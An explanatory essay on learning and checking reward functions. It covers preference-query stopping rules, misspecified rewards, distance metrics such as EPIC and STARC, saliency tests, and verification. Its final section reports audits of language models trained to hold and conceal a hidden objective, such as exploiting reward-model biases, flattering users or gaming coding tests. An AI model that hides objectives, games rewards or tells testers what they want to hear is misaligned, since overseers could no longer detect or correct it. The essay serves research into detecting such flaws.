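*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the learner choose which environment the expert acts in. After a warm-up that cycles through all the environments, the guaranteed regret falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations. But the length of the warm-up depends on the true reward, so nobody can compute it, and the experimenters set it to a third of the budget. In random mazes, the method did better without a warm-up. It needed 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that cycling through the mazes reached with 100.

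### When to stop asking for preferences

Learners that ask people to compare clips have stopping rules too. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), each question has a cost, and the robot stops when even the best remaining question would cost more than the information it is expected to provide:

information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known

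Suppose half of the rewards in the posterior give a 90% chance that the person prefers clip A, and the other half give a 10% chance. The overall chance is 50%, so the person's answer has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the reward would leave 0.47 bits, so the answer is expected to provide 0.53 bits of information about the reward. If the clips are so similar that every reward gives a 50% chance, the answer provides no information, because the person would be guessing. If the robot asks only questions expected to provide at least 0.6 bits, it would ask neither. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) applies the same rule to a robot that learns from both demonstrations and preferences.

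This is a sensible way to avoid wasting people's time, but stopping shows only that further questions would reveal too little to justify the time they take. The robot may still have high regret. It may also have used its questions to learn about weights that don't affect its behaviour.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, base their rule on the loss instead. A person compares options in pairs and states how many times better one is than the other. After each answer, the software finds the leading option. For every other option, it computes the probability that choosing the leader would lose more than 5% relative to that option, and it stops when these probabilities add up to 10% or less. An example with seven drinks uses a simpler version of the rule, which bounds the chance of picking the wrong winner. Two extra questions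 reduced the total from 35% to 4.9%, and the software stopped with the right winner after 8 of the 21 possible comparisons.

In simulations with 11 or 15 options, between 28% and 70% of runs met the criterion, and the rest reached the cap on the number of questions. With a cautious prior about how noisy people's answers are, at most 9.5% of the runs that met the criterion had a loss above 5%, just within the promised limit of 10%. With a prior whose expected noise was half as large, that share rose to between 17.1% and 17.7% at the highest noise level. The simulated people otherwise followed the assumed model, so a wrong guess about the amount of noise was enough to push the share above 10%.

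For RLHF, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a guarantee on the number of labels that adapts to the difficulty of the problem, whereas earlier guarantees mostly covered the worst case. The choice of questions can greatly change how many answers are needed. In a simulation in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), random questions needed 958 answers to bring the error in predicted preferences down to 10%. Questions chosen for how much information they would provide needed 563, and questions about pairs whose order was still unresolved needed 413. With a linear reward model, the error levelled off above 10% even with this last method, because the model could not represent what the simulated person wanted.

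### How the bound can be confidently wrong

Every probability in these rules comes from a posterior, so it is only as reliable as the assumed features, prior and model of the demonstrator. More data narrows the posterior whether or not those assumptions are right.

A wrong model of the demonstrator can make the learner worse informed than it was at the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) considers a robot that assumes people already know which options are good, when they are still learning. After five observed choices, the robot's posterior was a worse estimate of the true reward than its prior for several kinds of simulated human. In a grid world with a similar mismatch, *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) found that the probability assigned to the true reward barely rose above 4% after 181 trajectories.

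A missing feature can also make the learner stop while its true regret is high. For the car that has no feature for leaving room for cyclists, every reward in the posterior is a weighted sum of the other two features, keeping up with traffic and keeping a safe gap. The car loses at most 0.14 under any of these rewards that makes the instructor's driving optimal, so nearly all 100 samples give a regret close to zero and the learner stops. Under the true reward, the instructor earns 6.2 and the car earns 3.38. If the instructor's driving is the best possible and a random driver would earn 2, the true normalised regret is 2.82/4.2, or 67%. Sampling 10,000 rewards instead of 100 would not help, because none of them would include the cyclist feature.

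*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) offers a way to learn about features that the robot can measure but the person's teaching neglected. It directs preference questions at these features and explains to the person what to pay attention to. In simulation, this method did up to 30.8% better than standard active learning when there were few questions, and in a user study both the targeting and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward. It presumably can't help with a feature the robot can't represent.

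The bound also covers only the environment the learner computes it for. On the school road, the car's choice has no regret at the old odds under either reward, so the learner would stop. The Bayesian method has an advantage over patience here, because engineers who can simulate the new odds can compute the bound for them too. Suppose the car plans to take the side road, and half of the sampled rewards are indifferent to the crowd of children while the other half are averse to it. That plan's regret at the new odds is 0 under the indifferent reward and 1.9 under the averse one. The 99th smallest regret is therefore 1.9, and it stays there however often the instructor drives at the old odds. The learner would keep asking for demonstrations until someone showed it a drive on a day when the road was usually crowded.

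## Which tests after training can expose a reward that only fits its data?

The Bayesian bound on regret depends on the same assumptions as the reward it is used to check. After training, engineers can look for evidence that depends less on those assumptions. They can train a new policy on the reward, compare it with rewards from other runs, inspect the network that computes it, or question the finished system.

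### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

The most direct test is to freeze the reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and see what that policy does. The new policy starts by acting at random, so the frozen reward has to guide it through bad behaviour that the original policy had long since stopped producing.

On HalfCheetah, the simulated runner that McKinney and colleagues used, more training improved the original policy, but new policies trained on the learned reward did worse. In every run, the reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons spread over 50 rounds. The researchers varied how much the original policy trained between rounds, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

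The labels came from the true reward through the Bradley–Terry model, as the reward model assumed, so a wrong model of how people choose can't explain the reversal. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the choice of clips caused it. A policy that trains a lot between rounds soon runs well, so most of the clips show good running. The reward model then learns little about how to get from flailing to running, which a new policy has to do first.

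Gleave and colleagues found a similar gap with adversarial IRL in a simulated maze. The original policy had an average return of −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the final learned reward averaged −27.3, a failure that evaluating only the original policy would have missed.

McKinney and colleagues did not find the reversal in a 10-by-10 grid, where new policies did slightly better than the originals and extra training did not harm them.

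In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a flawed reward that a person wrote and learn a correction from comparisons. One such reward, for insulin dosing, put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health. They repaired rewards for insulin dosing, motorway traffic and pandemic lockdowns, then used the repaired rewards to train new policies with different random seeds. The new policies were nearly optimal in all three tasks. With further training, the traffic and lockdown policies stayed as good or improved, but the insulin policy eventually got worse.

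Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. That is sensible for someone who has to use the reward, but it is a lenient test. The fault in the insulin reward appeared only when training ran well past that point, so a retraining test should also run well past it.

The test requires at least one more training run and someone to judge the new policy. These researchers could score it with the true reward. Engineers who don't have the true reward can still ask people whether the new policy does about as well as the original, and a large gap is a warning. But if both policies drive too close to cyclists just outside the camera's view, people who see only the footage will approve of both.

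### Comparing rewards from different seeds

Engineers can also repeat the reward learning with a different random seed, which changes details such as the network's starting weights. If the two learned rewards have the same validation score but rank new drives differently, they can't both be right, so the data did not determine which ranking is correct. This test requires new drives, but no labels for them and no access to the true reward.

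*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that models differing only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, could do equally well on held-out data but behave differently on stress tests. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that this variation also increases the evidence needed to call one model better than another.

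Language reward models have the same problem. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 of these models. They performed similarly on data like their training data but diverged on other data. Pairs built from the same pretrained network agreed much more than other pairs, but some of this agreement came from shared errors. When a response was chosen because one model scored it highest, other models with the same pretraining also overestimated its quality.

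Agreement between reward models is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two models are each right about 80% of new pairs. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68% of pairs and are right in 94% of those cases. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time. Agreement alone doesn't show which errors the models share. For example, five networks trained only on smoothness measurements would all miss the cyclist.

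Averaging several rewards can still remove the errors they don't share. McKinney and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original policy rarely left that room, so the data said little about the outer one, and single reward networks sometimes gave very high rewards there by accident. Some new policies trained on a single network's reward did much better than the original, but almost as many earned close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original, and the original policies hardly changed.

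A rough calculation shows why five networks can be enough. Suppose the best true reward is 10, the outer room has 200 cells worth 0, and a network's error in each cell is random with a standard deviation of 5. The largest of 200 such errors is about 13.7 on average, so the new policy will probably find a cell that looks better than the goal. Averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation by √5, which lowers the largest error to about 6.1, below the goal's 10. But if all five networks had the same error of 13.7 in one cell, the average error there would still be 13.7. Consistent with this, *Helping or Herding?* found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

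### Measuring the distance to a known reward

In a benchmark with a known true reward, one can measure how far the learned reward is from it without training a policy. But rewards with very different numbers can be equivalent, for instance because of potential shaping. EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues introduced and Tien and colleagues used on their robots, deals with this in two steps.

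The first step replaces each reward with a standard version that shaping can't change:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving the bridge by 10, it also lowers the average reward for leaving the bridge by 10. The formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a sample of transitions:

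distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that it limits regret:

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how much more often the best policies make some transition than it appears in the sample. The bound is loose. Suppose every true reward is 1 or −1, which makes the size 1, and γ is 0.9. Regret then can't exceed 20, and even when K is 1, a distance of 0.1 guarantees only that regret is at most 16.

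In practice, the distance predicted results better than the bound suggests. This table shows the maze experiment, with distances measured on two samples of transitions, one from a policy acting at random and the other from a mix of random and expert behaviour.

| Reward | Distance, random sample | Distance, mixed sample | True return of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 |
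| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward so that the distance would miss its flaw. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot, so on the random sample this reward is closer to the true reward than the one learned from preferences is. Like held-out accuracy, the distance can't detect an error in a place that the sample hardly covers.

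EPIC also ignores how likely each outcome is. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that it therefore scores the reward on transitions far from the training data, where a network's output may be meaningless. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that use the environment's real odds. Their standard version removes S′-redistribution as well as shaping. On the school road, one such distance works like this:

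| | Indifferent to the crowd | Averse, side road 50% likely to be empty | Averse, side road 10% likely to be empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward (side road, main road) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (−1.4, 0.5) |
| Minus the average over both roads | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, −0.25) | (−0.95, 0.95) |
| Scaled to length 1 | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Distance from the indifferent reward | 0 | 0 | 2 |

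The two rewards are practically the same at the old odds but opposites at the new ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that a distance of this kind is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically in the given environment. They also prove that it bounds worst-case regret from above and below, so worst-case regret is small if and only if the distance is small. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

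The estimates are rougher in continuous environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself. The real distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71. Such estimates can rank rewards, but they can't show that one of them is close to the true reward.

All of this needs a true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around this. The first is to build a trusted stand-in. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and the learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, then the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. But establishing the 0.05 again requires the true reward. The second is to group rewards from different methods and data and trust the larger groups more, which works only if the methods don't produce the same errors. I think these distances are most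 useful for testing a learning method on benchmarks before anyone relies on it elsewhere.

### Looking at what the reward responds to

Interpretability methods need access to the network but not to a true reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* used saliency maps, which show how strongly the output depends on each part of the input. It then tested what the maps suggested by using counterfactual inputs, situations made by hand to tell explanations apart.

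One of their networks scored moves in a small grid, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a coloured goal block and 0 otherwise. The network received a picture from before the move and one from after it. The true rule needs both, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. The saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second picture. The researchers guessed that it had learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible, and three edited pictures supported this:

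| Edited picture | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, agent reaches one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goals, agent reaches one | 1 | Negative |

This is the network that happened to train good policies anyway. It learned from the true reward values for an expert's moves, with no noise or human judgement, and still ended up with a different rule that fitted those values.

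The researchers found another shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest. The reward network depended mainly on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. In Breakout the display changes one step later, so the network had to rely on the ball.

A problem that a saliency map reveals in a learned reward may not affect the behaviour of a policy trained on it. When the researchers hid the score in Seaquest, the reward network's output became much noisier, yet a policy trained on that output still earned 540 points, against 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the score visible, the policy trained on the learned reward earned 712 points and the one trained on the true reward earned 1,746. Saliency maps also don't distinguish changes in output that affect the best policy from changes that don't. For example, multiplying every reward by 100 would change the output enormously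 without affecting the best policy, while swapping the rewards of the two best states would change the output slightly and the best policy completely.

For the car, engineers could edit a cyclist into a frame and see whether the score falls. This test takes a few minutes and might have revealed the missing feature. But someone has to think of cyclists first, and the researchers warn that searching and finding nothing could give engineers a false sense of security.

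### A driving test for rewards

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, try to replace this guesswork with a short test that provably covers every situation. In their setting, the tester knows the true reward, the robot always takes the best action under its own reward, and both rewards are weighted sums of the same features.

Wherever the tester considers action a better than action b, the robot's weights w′ must satisfy

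w′ · (features expected after a − features expected after b) > 0

The inequality has to be strict, because otherwise a robot with zero reward for everything would pass, although it might do anything. Many of these conditions follow from others, so the tester can drop the redundant ones and turn the rest into questions. In a small island grid, where the tester values the goal at 50, ordinary ground at −1 and water at −50, two questions are enough. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than walk over more ground, and the other that it prefers ground to water. Any robot that meets the assumptions and answers both correctly behaves optimally in that grid.

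Testers can learn more if they design the environments themselves. Brown and colleagues prove that observing a robot's whole policy in two specially designed environments can determine whether it is aligned, to within a chosen tolerance, in every environment with the same states and the same true reward. Checking a reward is therefore easier than learning one, because the number of queries needed for learning grows with the number of states.

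If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, exact verification is impossible. A robot that acts partly at random may give the right answer once and do something else the next time.

The approach is weaker when people can't state their reward. Brown and colleagues then infer the reward from people's preferences and build the test from the inferred reward. In a driving simulator with a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate. If it were equally accurate for good and bad rewards, a good reward would be about 2.6 times as likely to pass as a bad one (a likelihood ratio of 0.72/0.28).

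The assumption of shared features can also let a car that ignores cyclists get full marks, because a test built from smoothness and speed has no questions about cyclists. The proof also assumes that each answer truly reports the robot's reward, so it doesn't cover a system that has learned to give the answers its testers want.

### Audits of models with a planted objective

Researchers study that possibility by training language models to have a known hidden objective and asking auditors to find it. Unlike ordinary training, this produces models that are known to have failed, so researchers can measure how often a bad model passes the audit.

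In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes 52 of these biases, all invented, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. Further training taught the model to conceal its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective.

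Asking such a model about its objective doesn't work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) put simple audit questions to a replica built on Llama 3.3 70B, and it never admitted to exploiting reward models. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to the ordinary version of Llama, which has no planted objective. The model gave false confessions on four, including that it had a hidden objective.

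Comparing the model with an earlier version works better. *Diff Mining* looks for words that become more probable after the extra training. The top of the list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), which feature in two of the biases, and "AI", which hints at the biases' common theme. Auditors need a clean earlier version for this, and they still have to interpret the words.

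Sheshadri and colleagues measured audits on a larger scale, using 56 models built by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. A flawed reward could plausibly teach some of these behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or writing code that passes only the listed tests. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if one was right.

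| Investigator's tools, or type of model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Best tool: a helper model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Easiest models, average over all tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest models, average over all tools | 22.2% |

The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned from example conversations, followed by training that penalised confessions. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

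These figures limit what a clean audit can prove. If an auditor never accuses an innocent model, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 1 divided by the share of guilty models that also come out clean. This ratio is 1/0.645, or about 1.6, with ordinary conversation and 1/0.42, or about 2.4, with the best tool. Any false accusations would lower both. A more capable investigator would presumably do better, since this one often had useful evidence but failed to understand it. For one model that cheated on coding tests, a tool pointed to features about programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

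Real failures may also be harder to find than planted ones. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. Four techniques for looking inside the models still gave widely varying results. Quirks were often hardest to detect when they had been mixed into the model's original preference training instead of added afterwards. A flawed reward model would influence a policy during that stage, so success rates from models with quirks added afterwards probably overstate how often these techniques would detect such a flaw.
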